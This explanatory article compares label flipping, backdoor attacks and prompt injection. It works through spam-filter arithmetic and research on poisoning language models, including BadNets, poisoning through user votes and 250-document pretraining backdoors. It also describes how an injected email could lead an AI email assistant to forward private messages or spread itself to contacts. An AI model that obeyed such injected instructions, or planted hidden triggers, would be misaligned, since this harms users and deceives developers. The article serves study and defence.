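# Label flipping, backdoor attacks and prompt injection: how hard each is and who could carry it out

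## The three attacks and what makes an attack hard

Label flipping, backdoor attacks and prompt injection all make a machine-learning system behave against the wishes of its builders or users. Label flipping corrupts the answers a model learns from. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. Prompt injection inserts instructions into what a finished model reads, without changing its training. All three belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit such systems' dependence on data. An attacker needs very different things for each, mostly because the attacks take place at different stages of a model's development and use.

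### How a model is made and used

A spam filter is a simple case. Its makers collect emails and attach a label to each, "spam" or "not spam". The filter itself is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an email into an estimated probability of spam. Training means adjusting the parameters until the estimates agree with the labels as well as they can. Write x_i for an email, y_i for its label and f_θ for the filter with parameters θ. The training program then looks for the θ that makes the average error over all n examples smallest:

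error(θ) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

The symbol ℓ is a penalty for disagreement between the filter and the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the labelled answer. If an email is labelled "spam" and the filter gives spam a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11; if the filter gives it 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many times. The calculation uses the labels as given, and no term in it measures whether they are true.

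Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in material gathered largely from the internet. Nobody has to write labels, because the right answer is whatever text comes next. Smaller rounds of fine-tuning then shape the model's behaviour. People write good answers for the model to imitate, or compare answers and mark the better one. Unlike pretraining, fine-tuning therefore relies on human judgements, which can be false.

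When someone uses the model, the application combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) with the user's request and any outside material the task calls for, such as a web page or an email. The model receives all of this as one stream of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database treats text from a stranger as a command. Developers can mark off untrusted text or train models to give some sources of instructions priority over others, but according to the taxonomy, the available measures do not give full protection.

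### Where an outsider can reach a model

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that dataset makers often invite strangers to contribute data, whereas ordinary computer security keeps strangers out. An outsider can act passively, by putting corrupted material on the web for a collecting program to pick up, or actively, by sending it straight to a system that learns from what it receives, such as a spam filter. Attackers have opportunities throughout a model's life.

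| Moment | What goes into the model | How an outsider might reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Text gathered from the web | Publish pages, or buy web domains to which a dataset's list of links points |
| Fine-tuning | Written answers and ratings from many people | Become one of the contributors |
| Retraining of a running service | Fresh examples and user reports | Open an account and send reports |
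| Adoption of another party's model | Finished parameters | Publish an altered model and wait for someone to build on it |
| Use | Requests, web pages, documents, emails | Write something that the model will read |

Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training, as difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training process. In each documented case they list, the target kept learning from new material after its release. The targets were Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter; Gmail's spam filter; and VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files. In the VirusTotal case, people submitted altered samples of one family of ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment) through a virus-sharing platform so that the service would misclassify that family.

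### One email service, three attacks

Suppose an email service has a spam filter, retrained regularly on its users' reports, and an AI assistant that reads and summarises the inbox and can send replies. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that can act through tools. A spammer could attack this service in three different ways.

He can open accounts, send spam to them and report it as "not spam". If the service accepts the reports, false labels enter the next round of training. Drawing on Google's anti-abuse work, Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts to skew the Gmail filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but did not report that any succeeded. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system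 that tracks senders' reputations, rather than relying on one model.

The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines label flipping, less commonly called "tag flipping", as data poisoning by an adversary who can change only the training labels. Data poisoning is any attack that works through control of part of the training data. Their main text uses "label flipping" more loosely, to include someone who makes up new examples with wrong labels. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing difficulty, since a person who can only mark emails as "not spam" has much less power than one who can also write the emails.

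The spammer might want to get certain messages through rather than weaken the whole filter. He picks an odd phrase and arranges for the filter to train on many emails that contain it, all labelled "not spam". The filter still catches ordinary spam and its makers notice nothing wrong, but messages containing the phrase now tend to pass. This weakness is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. NIST defines a backdoor poisoning attack as one that makes a model behave as the adversary chooses on inputs that follow a particular pattern. The spammer planted this backdoor with false labels, so the categories can overlap. A filter can also have a backdoor without any poisoned emails, if the service builds it on a model that somebody else has already altered.

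For prompt injection, the attacker can ignore the filter's training. He writes an email that contains instructions for the assistant. When the assistant opens the inbox to summarise it, it receives those instructions in the same input as the owner's request and may act on them. The harms that Vassilev and colleagues describe for a model inside an email client include forwarding private emails to an attacker and sending the malicious message to everyone in the contact list, so that it spreads like a worm.

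NIST defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits how untrusted input is combined with a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The attack is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the attacker's text is in a page, email or file that the model reads for someone else. The spammer's email is an indirect attack, and the victim of such attacks is often the user. A related term is "jailbreak", an attack by a user who wants to get around the restrictions on a model's answers.

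### Five measures of difficulty

How hard an attack is depends on the position the attacker must hold as well as the skill they need. People often call an attack "easy" when they mean that it takes little skill, but it may still require a position that few people hold. A bank clerk with the key to the vault, for example, needs little skill to rob it, but most people don't have the key. Five measures help to distinguish position from skill.

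*Access* is what the attacker must be able to change or add to. It may be training labels, whole training examples, the model's parameters, or only the material that a model reads in use. Goldblum and colleagues separate attacks that need only the training data from attacks that act during both training and use. They place backdoors in the second group, because someone has to plant the behaviour and later present the trigger. The spammer can easily present the trigger, because anybody can send an email. If the filter sees only a company's internal messages, presenting the trigger could be harder than planting the behaviour.

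The share of a dataset that an attacker must control can mislead about how hard an attack is, because the same share of a larger dataset means more data to tamper with. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an adversary could make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. Rather than flipping labels, the attack put words from legitimate mail into messages that were correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learned to treat ordinary mail as spam too. In a personal archive of 10,000 emails, 1% is 100 emails, but in a dataset of a billion messages it is ten million.

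*Knowledge* means both general know-how and information about the particular target. An attack is "white-box" if the attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and design, "black-box" if he knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user sees, and "grey-box" if his knowledge is somewhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues class label flipping as a simple black-box strategy, but methods that calculate the most damaging poison may need white-box access. Extra information often improves an attack without being necessary. In the SpamBayes case, Goldblum and colleagues explain, an attacker who had a sample of the victim's legitimate mail could copy its vocabulary, and could otherwise use a dictionary.

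*Money and computing* covers what the attacker pays. The victim usually pays for the training run, but the attacker can have other costs. A service can limit how much of the training data any small group of users supplies, which forces the spammer to find more accounts and internet addresses. Bursztein describes busy black markets that sell both. Calculating subtle poison also takes hardware. Goldblum and colleagues report that MetaPoison, a method for altering training images so that their labels still look right, needs many graphics processors to run efficiently.

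*Feedback* means whether the attacker can see that the attack worked. A spammer can send a message to his own account and see which folder it lands in. Somebody who puts false text on a web page, hoping that a language model will train on it, may never learn whether any developer collected the page. Bursztein advises defenders to tell attackers as little as possible, as late as possible, and to limit how often anyone can test the system. Criminals sell services that test malicious files against all the antivirus programs before use, which suggests that the advice is sound.

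The last measure is *time to effect, with durability*. A prompt injection can work as soon as a model reads it. It normally stops working when the text leaves the model's context, unless the model has saved it somewhere, though damage already done can remain. Poisoned data has no effect until a model is trained on it, and the developer may test the new model before release. Bursztein recommends comparing each retrained filter with its predecessor and requiring it to pass a fixed set of known cases. The wait can be short when a system learns continuously. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Tay was poisoned and withdrawn after less than 24 hours of contact with users in 2016.

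It is harder to predict how long the effects of poisoning will last. When many devices train one shared model, a backdoor tends to fade once the attacker's devices stop taking part, but researchers have found that some backdoors in pretrained language models survive later fine-tuning and extra safety training.

### Who attacks, and what counts as success

This comparison refers to four kinds of attacker. A layperson uses only a browser and consumer apps. A hobbyist can run code that other people wrote, including published attack tools. A practitioner trains models professionally. An insider is anyone with legitimate write access to the data or the model. Only the first three categories describe skill, so a temporary worker who labels emails in a spreadsheet may be both a layperson and an insider. An ordinary user who presses "not spam" is not an insider, because the service decides what to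 do with the report.

Laypeople with no technical skill can also carry out an attack if enough of them take part. In 2017 a group of users of the internet forum 4chan tried to lower the ranking of CNN's app by leaving thousands of one-star ratings, which Bursztein counts as a form of data poisoning.

How hard an attack is depends as much on what the attacker has to achieve as on who he is. The easiest goal is any visible effect, such as a worse filter or an assistant that writes nonsense. It is harder to cause a specific effect chosen in advance. The hardest goal is a chosen effect that lasts on a chosen target, such as one company's filter still letting the phrase through after its next retraining. The SpamBayes work covers the first two goals. Nelson and colleagues made the filter useless, which is a visible effect, and also built focused attacks that stopped victims from receiving specific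 emails, which is a chosen one.

A higher grade does not always mean that the attacker is more likely to get caught. Vassilev and colleagues note that wholesale damage shows up in the accuracy figures that developers already watch. Poisoning aimed at a few inputs, however, is notoriously hard to defend against. Some attackers also don't need the top grade. For example, a thief who wants one confidential email needs the assistant to follow the malicious instruction only once.

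An attack success rate means little without its denominator, which can be all attempts or, for a backdoor, only the inputs that contain the trigger. Suppose that an injected email works once in a hundred tries. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 95% at about 300 emails. Real tries are seldom independent, because the same text sent to the same model tends to fail in the same way and a service may block the sender after the tenth email, so the true chance could be much lower. Even so, a 1% success rate can be enough for an attacker who sends email in bulk.

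## Label flipping: how wrong labels change a model

Training treats every label as correct, so each false label pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The damage depends more on which labels are false than on how many. Random errors across a large dataset can leave a model's decisions unchanged, while a hundred or so false labels on one kind of example can reverse its decisions about that kind.

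### What a filter learns from false labels

In the spam filter example, spam is class 1 and legitimate mail is class 0. An email's features, x, are everything about it that the filter takes into account, such as its words and its sender, and η(x) is the true chance that an email with those features is spam. Many emails are ambiguous. If seven in ten emails with features x are spam, η(x) is 0.7.

Among the training emails that look like x, let q be the share with the label "spam". If the filter gives all of these emails a spam probability of p, its average penalty on them is

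−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. A filter with ample data and enough flexibility therefore learns the share of spam labels among similar emails. With honest labels that share is η(x), so a filter that blocks everything scoring above 0.5 blocks whatever is more likely than not to be spam.

Now suppose that somebody flips each label with probability ρ, whatever its class. An email can get the label "spam" in two ways: it is spam and its label survives, or it is legitimate and its label flips. Adding the two chances gives

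q = (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η) = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ

If η is 0.5, q is also 0.5 for any ρ. As long as ρ is below 0.5, every email stays on the same side of the cut. With 30% of labels flipped, an email with a true spam chance of 0.9 scores 0.66 and one with a chance of 0.1 scores 0.34. The filter is less confident but sorts the mail exactly as before. At ρ = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that the filter learns to classify spam as legitimate and legitimate mail as spam.

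An attacker who wants spam delivered has no reason to flip in both directions. If he flips only spam labels to "not spam", legitimate mail never gets a false "spam" label, and

q = (1 − ρ)η

The filter now blocks an email only if η is greater than 1/(2(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.3 the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, so the filter lets borderline spam through but still blocks obvious spam. At ρ = 0.4 the threshold is about 0.83. At ρ = 0.5 it reaches 1, and the filter blocks nothing.

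The formula applies separately to each kind of email that the filter can tell apart, so a spammer who only wants his own mail to get through can flip far fewer than half of all spam labels. Say that the filter trains on 100,000 emails, half of them spam, and that the spam includes 200 correctly labelled emails from his domain. He would need about 25,000 flips if he flipped spam labels at random, but only 101 if he flipped labels on his own mail. Those 101 flips change about 0.1% of the dataset, but they raise ρ to just over one half for emails from his domain. If he could only send new mail and report it as "not spam", he would need 201 reports to outnumber the 200 correct labels.

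The example assumes that the filter's decision depends heavily on the sender, as it did at Google. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen), an early account of the company's filters, describes a reputation score for each source of mail, such as an internet address or a domain. The system calculated the score partly from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", and it immediately labelled mail from sources with very low scores as spam. Many users rarely or never reported mail, and many hardly ever checked their spam folders for mistakes. Honest "Not Spam" clicks were therefore scarce, which made false ones easier to notice but also gave each one more weight.

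### Where the formula stops working

The filter needs enough emails from each sender for the share of flipped labels to stay close to the flip probability. If the training set has only five emails from a sender and each label flips with probability 0.3, the chance that three or more flip is about 16%. With 101 emails, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is well under one in ten thousand. Random errors can therefore mislead the filter about rare cases even when they don't affect common ones.

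The model also has to be flexible enough to fit different labels for different kinds of examples. A linear model draws one straight boundary through all the data, so false labels in one place can shift its predictions elsewhere. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares several models on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 5% to 20% of the labels flipped. At 20%, logistic regression, a linear model, lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points.

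A model can also be too flexible. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that deep networks can memorise poisoned examples without performing noticeably worse on clean ones. A network that has memorised a false label may repeat it for very similar inputs, even where most labels are correct.

Not every filter uses a cutoff of 0.5. Losing a job offer in the spam folder is worse than seeing one more advertisement, so a cautious service might block only emails that score above 0.9. Random flips in both directions then do real harm, because at ρ = 0.1 even an email that is certainly spam scores only 0.9, and the filter blocks nothing. The developers could fix this by resetting the cutoff with a set of correctly labelled emails, if they have one.

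With those exceptions, experiments show the pattern the formula predicts, with little effect at low rates and then a sudden change. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) includes a test on a small classifier that separates network attacks from normal traffic. Relabelling 56 or 113 of the 1,134 attack examples as normal, about 5% and 10%, had no measurable success, and the classifier still caught every attack in the test set. According to the formula, these flips move the cut only to about 0.53 and 0.56, and few examples are likely to lie in such a narrow band. At the highest of the three rates tested, the classifier's behaviour changed abruptly. The clean model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points between training runs, so the test could not have revealed a small loss of accuracy at the lower rates.

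### Choosing which labels to flip

The attacks described so far require almost no knowledge of the model, but an attacker who knows it can look for the flips that do the most damage. Early work on this concerned support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible gap. The boundary depends only on the examples closest to it and those on the wrong side of it. An example deep inside its own class normally has no influence, but flipping its label puts it far on the wrong side, where it can pull the boundary towards itself.

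*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), by Battista Biggio and colleagues, found that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert a support vector machine, though it described the investigation as preliminary. It also proposed a simple correction to the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between training examples from which the classifier calculates its boundary. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, treated the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the set of at most B label flips that makes the trained model perform worst. Their algorithm significantly degraded the classifiers they attacked.

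The search is hard because the attacker has to know how each set of flips would affect the victim's training. There are about 10²⁴² ways to choose 100 labels out of 10,000, so nobody can try them all. Practical methods use approximations, and they usually need the training data or similar data, and a model to experiment on, which does not have to be the victim's. Zhao and colleagues describe a method that repeatedly adjusts its flips to increase the damage, and report that the results carry over to models the attacker has not seen. Their survey also lists a method that plants a backdoor through label changes alone.

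Chosen flips take more skill than blind ones, and they also require more access to the data. Somebody who presses "not spam" can label only the emails that reach his accounts. To flip the 100 most damaging labels in the whole dataset, he usually needs access to the file where the labels are stored. With that access, he may not need the mathematics. In the example of the spammer's domain, sorting the file by sender would be enough to find the labels to flip.

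### How many labels it takes in practice

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested blind flips aimed at one class in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. Each participant has full control of their own labels but holds only a small part of the data. The experiment started with a small image-recognition network that could already name ten kinds of sketches, and ten simulated participants trained its last layer for 50 rounds. The malicious participants relabelled all their circles as doughnuts and otherwise followed the training procedure. The attack success rate was the share of 500 ordinary circle drawings that the final model classified as doughnuts.

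| Malicious participants, of 10 | Share of all circle labels flipped | Circles taken for doughnuts | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Five attackers made up half of the participants but did no damage, because they happened to hold only 296 of the 1,381 circles. Three attackers who held 888 circles did some damage. As the formula suggests, the result depended on the share of false labels within the class rather than the share of participants who were malicious.

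The 12.6% success rate is lower than the formula predicts when nearly two thirds of the circles have false labels. This is partly because the model had already learned to recognise circles before the attack began, and the success rate was still rising slowly when training stopped. The model's earlier training had also included 403 of the 500 test circles, correctly labelled. However, doughnuts resemble circles, so this confusion is easier to cause than most. Each row of the table comes from a single run.

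After some preparation, a 50-round run of the experiment took about 12 seconds on Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser. A hobbyist could repeat the experiment in an afternoon, but getting hold of most of the examples of a class in somebody else's system would be harder.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026), a preprint on a model that recognises vehicles by their sound, reports much smaller numbers. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of about 9,600 recordings, reportedly made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The training set contained only about 182 trucks, so the attack changed some 26% of that class, which would still be far below one half. However, the figures do not fit together well. Trucks made up about 2.7% of the recordings, so if the clean model had recognised them, misclassifying nearly all of them should have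 lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the reported accuracy did not change. Flipping two or four times as many labels made no difference to the success rate either, and the largest attack supposedly flipped 192 labels, more than the number of trucks available. The clean model may already have been mistaking most trucks for cars, and the preprint gives its error rate only as "≈0%".

The preprint's arithmetic about detection is sound, however. If a class makes up a fraction β of the test examples, a model that stops recognising it loses at most β in overall accuracy. In the sketch experiment, circles were a tenth of the test set, and misclassifying nearly all of them lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, which anybody would notice. For a class that makes up 1%, ordinary variation between training runs could hide the loss. Developers who check accuracy separately for each class would still see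 it, provided that their test labels are correct.

### Where strangers can write labels

Most people cannot edit a company's training data, but they can press buttons whose results may end up in it. Email services have the longest record of such abuse. In 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut spammer and his companies for gaming Hotmail's spam filter. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that phony webmail accounts had marked the messages as "not spam". An associate of the spammer argued that the messages weren't spam, since so many users had moved them out of their junk folders.

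Spammers also used other people's accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, describe bots that used large collections of compromised webmail accounts to cast false votes on incoming spam. These votes helped the senders keep using their internet addresses for longer. A stolen account is probably more useful for this than a new one, because it has a history of normal use.

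The mass "not spam" reports against Gmail, a technique Bursztein calls "model skewing", belong to the same tradition. He described the groups behind them as advanced, but they probably stood out for their supply of accounts rather than their knowledge of machine learning. Taylor and colleagues had already seen spammers use programs to create thousands of accounts. To get past the picture puzzles meant to stop them, the spammers sent the puzzles to large numbers of people, some paid and some unaware of whom they were helping.

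Bursztein also found people using the same buttons to report legitimate content as abusive, either to hurt a competitor or to take revenge, and a black-market post on how to use Google to take out a rival. The false label here is "abusive", and the victim is whoever published the content.

Ratings are another kind of label that strangers can write. A shop's recommendation system uses them to learn which products to show each customer, so fake customers can promote a product by rating it highly. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker calculates which combination of ratings does the most damage, then submits it through fake users. A review seller can leave a thousand five-star ratings without that calculation, but a crude campaign is easier to spot.

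Paid crowd work gives strangers more direct access. Companies hire people online, often for a few cents per item, to say what a picture shows or which of two answers is better. These workers are insiders and need no technical skill to give false answers, but they usually cannot choose which items they label. An attacker who wants a particular result has to wait for the right items to come up or have enough accounts to see most of them.

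### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Many chatbots let users rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers may use these votes in later fine-tuning. Each vote is a label, but users also write the questions, so they can create examples as well as judge them, although they can't write the chatbot's answers.

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested how much one ordinary user could change a model within these limits. Their simulated attacker asked questions that the model sometimes answered with a false claim and sometimes with a true one, then voted for the false claim. The attack needs this variation because the attacker can't vote for a claim the model never produces, and further training would hardly change a model that always produces it.

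The researchers fine-tuned Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, including 200 from the attacker. They wanted the model to accept a fictional animal as real. It chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice tests before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker phrased the requests. In a second test, on false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

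A tenth of the votes was enough because the attacker cast every vote on the fictional animal. The spammer likewise needed a majority only among emails from his own domain. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. With 100 false votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of tests.

Multiple-choice tests make the attack look stronger than it is. When the researchers asked the model an open question, it returned to its original answer in all the smaller experiments about the animal and the news, including some with up to 40% poisoned data. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. The attack was more effective at producing insecure code. With the original 200 poisoned examples, the model used an unsafe setting in 60% of its answers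 to programming questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to override what it knows.

They also found that an attacker who could write answers into the training data was far more effective than one who could only vote on answers. When they inserted 200 false answers, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open answers. With 200 votes instead, it chose the false claim about the fictional animal in at most 65% of multiple-choice tests and almost never gave it in open answers.

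It is unclear how well the attack would work on a commercial chatbot. The researchers trained only two small open-weight models. When they used a different training method, which learns from pairs of answers, they reported an effect of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. They call this comparable to their main result, but it is much weaker. They did not train GPT-5 on the votes, and tested only whether it would produce the false claim on request, which it did in 43% of trials. The experiment also assumed that all 200 votes would reach the training data. One person could cast them in a little over three hours, at a minute each, but would not know whether the developer had used any of them until a new version came out, and perhaps not even then.

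### How defences change the odds

The oldest defence is to have several people label each item and take the majority. For example, three people might decide whether an email is spam, with honest workers wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another. Without an attacker, the majority is wrong for about 0.7% of items. If one of the three is an attacker, the wrong label wins only if at least one of the other two makes a mistake, which happens about 10% of the time. A lone attacker also sees only a few of the items, so he can change few labels. Two attackers on the same item can always outvote the honest worker. If the service assigns workers at random and 30% of them are attackers working together, at least two of the three will be attackers on about 22% of items, so the group controls those labels even if honest workers make no mistakes.

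Employers of crowd workers also mix in test questions with known answers and dismiss people who fail too many. This stops somebody who answers at random or lies about everything, but it is much less effective against a worker who lies only about trucks. If one test question in fifty concerns trucks, he has a two-in-three chance of seeing none among his first twenty test questions. A group can evade the tests more easily by comparing the questions they receive, since those that several members have seen unusually often are likely to be tests.

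Weighting people by reputation gives more influence to those who have been right before. Newcomers have little influence, so a lone attacker has to do a lot of honest work before his false answers matter. The weak point is how the system decides who was right. If it uses agreement with other workers, a large enough group can raise its own members' reputations and make honest people look unreliable. Goldblum and colleagues cite two successful attacks on systems that collect readings from people's phones, even though those systems already estimated which contributors were truthful.

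A small set of trusted answers gives the server a better basis for judging participants' changes. Perifanis and Pavlidis repeated their sketch experiment with FLTrust, a defence in which the server trains on 1,000 images that it knows to be clean and compares each participant's changes with its own. It gives more weight to participants whose changes point in a similar direction, and limits the size of every change. With three malicious participants, the success rate fell from 12.6% to 0.8%, close to the normal error rate, and the attackers' share of the influence fell from 34% to 19%. When all ten participants were malicious, the defence delayed the attack by a few rounds, but the success rate still reached 97.8% because there were no honest participants to give more weight to. *AntiFLipper* (2025) reports that a related method, which also adjusts its trust in participants, identified the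 malicious ones in tests on two standard image collections.

Outlier checks look for labels that disagree with those of similar examples. They work well against scattered flips, since a doughnut label among hundreds of circles stands out. Concentrated flips are harder to find this way, because once most emails from the spammer's domain are labeled "not spam", the correct labels are the outliers. An automatic cleaning program might then remove the correct labels, which would strengthen the attack.

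For public feedback buttons, where anyone can open an account, Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. A limit of five would cut the 200 votes in the chatbot experiment to five and probably stop a lone attacker. A group would need 40 accounts to cast 200 votes, a modest expense for people who already trade accounts by the thousand. Bursztein also advises services to check that user reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence before punishing anyone.

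All these checks happen before a label enters the final dataset, so they can't catch an insider who edits it afterwards. To detect such edits, Dahme proposes cryptographic fingerprints of the data, which change if anyone alters even one label after the dataset is signed. A fingerprint can't show whether a label was correct when the worker first entered it.

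## Backdoors: how a model learns a hidden trigger

When a spammer flips labels on mail from his own domain, the flipped labels have to outnumber the correct ones already there. If he instead uses a phrase that no legitimate email contains, there are no correct labels to outnumber, because every training email with that phrase is his. In most backdoors, the attacker similarly invents a new kind of example, labels all of it himself, and leaves the rest of the data alone.

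### How training builds the link

Take a simple filter with a weight for every word and phrase. It adds up the weights of those in an email and turns the total, s, into a spam probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A total of 4 gives 98% and a total of −4 gives 2%. The weight of the spammer's phrase, w, starts at zero. Each time the training program processes an email that contains the phrase, it changes w by

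−r × (p − y)

where y is the label (1 for spam, 0 for not spam) and r, the learning rate, sets the size of each adjustment. Emails without the phrase don't change w at all.

The spammer submits ordinary spam with the phrase added and the label "not spam". The filter gives the first such email a spam probability of 0.98, but the label is 0, so w falls by 0.98r. The weights of the other words in the email fall too, but those words also appear in thousands of correctly labelled spam emails, which push their weights back up. No email pushes w back up. If the other weights stay roughly where they were and r is 0.1, about 50 poisoned emails bring the total from 4 down to 0, where the spam probability is 50%. After about 80, it is below 30%. Halving the learning rate would double these numbers of emails, but they don't depend on the amount of clean mail.

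A neural network starts with no weight set aside for the trigger phrase, so training has to build a detector from the network's existing parts. It does this through the same small adjustments, as it would for any pattern that helps predict the label. If nearly all the examples were poisoned, the model could fit them by always giving the attacker's answer. With enough clean examples in the data, that would increase its error, so the model does better by giving the attacker's answer only when the trigger is present.

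### Success with the trigger, normal behaviour without it

Write T(x) for an input x with the trigger added, y* for the output the attacker wants, f_θ for the poisoned model and f_0 for the model that honest training would have produced. The attacker has two aims:

Pr[f_θ(T(x)) = y*] ≈ 1

Pr[f_θ(x) = f_0(x)] ≈ 1, for inputs x without the trigger

The probability in the top line is the attack success rate. The other line means that the model behaves like an unmodified one when the trigger is absent.

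Developers can't check the second condition directly, because they don't have f_0. They usually measure accuracy on a set of test inputs. If a share t of those inputs contains the trigger, the result is

test accuracy = (1 − t) × (accuracy without the trigger) + t × (accuracy with the trigger)

If the trigger is an odd phrase known only to the attacker, t is zero, so the model can fail on every triggered input without affecting the test result. Adding more ordinary test emails won't reveal the backdoor. Checking each class separately won't reveal it either, though that would expose a model that had stopped recognising trucks.

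A backdoor can also be too broad. If the filter lets through any email with an odd phrase, someone may set off the backdoor by accident and discover it. So researchers also measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. High near-trigger accuracy helps the attacker because it makes the backdoor harder to find by accident and the trigger harder to guess.

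### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack for neural networks. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who pays a company to train an image classifier. The user specifies the network's structure, receives the trained parameters, and accepts them only if accuracy on a private test set reaches some minimum. A dishonest company could easily add a second network to recognise the trigger, but the user would notice the extra parts. Gu and colleagues asked whether the network the user had specified could also detect the trigger.

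The researchers started with handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, where clean images were always dark. They added triggered copies of training images with false labels and retrained the network. They tested 90 versions of the single-pixel attack, one for each combination of true digit and false label. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's answer for at least 99.9% of triggered images. In the network's first layer, the researchers found filters that appeared to recognise only the trigger.

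The attack worked when triggered images were 10% of the training set, or thousands of images for this dataset. The attacker also controlled the whole training process, and Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the training settings to make the attack work, which someone who can only contribute data can't do.

They then trained a detector of American traffic signs to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a small sticker on it. With a yellow square as the trigger, the detector misread 90.3% of stop signs this way, while its average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. It also misread a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. A picture of a bomb worked slightly more often (94.2%), but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, so a developer who checked that class would have noticed a problem, though not its cause.

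Part of the backdoor survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a network trained without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the trigger was present. Some neurons in the American network had fired only when the trigger was present, and they still did so in the Swedish one. When the researchers made the connections into these neurons twenty times stronger, accuracy on triggered images fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, to 68.3%.

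### Two hundred and fifty documents

Pretraining has no labels to falsify, but an attacker can poison it by writing documents in which a trigger phrase is always followed by the text he wants. The model learns to continue the phrase with that text. Researchers had usually assumed that he would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models harder to attack, because they train on more text.

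Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset. They ran each combination three times with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

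The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. After training, they gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability of each token. It is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. The researchers took an increase of more than 50 to mean that the text had visibly broken down.

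With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so the attacker's whole contribution was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The poisoned documents, 420,000 tokens in total, made up 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest model's training text, the attacker would have had to write 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

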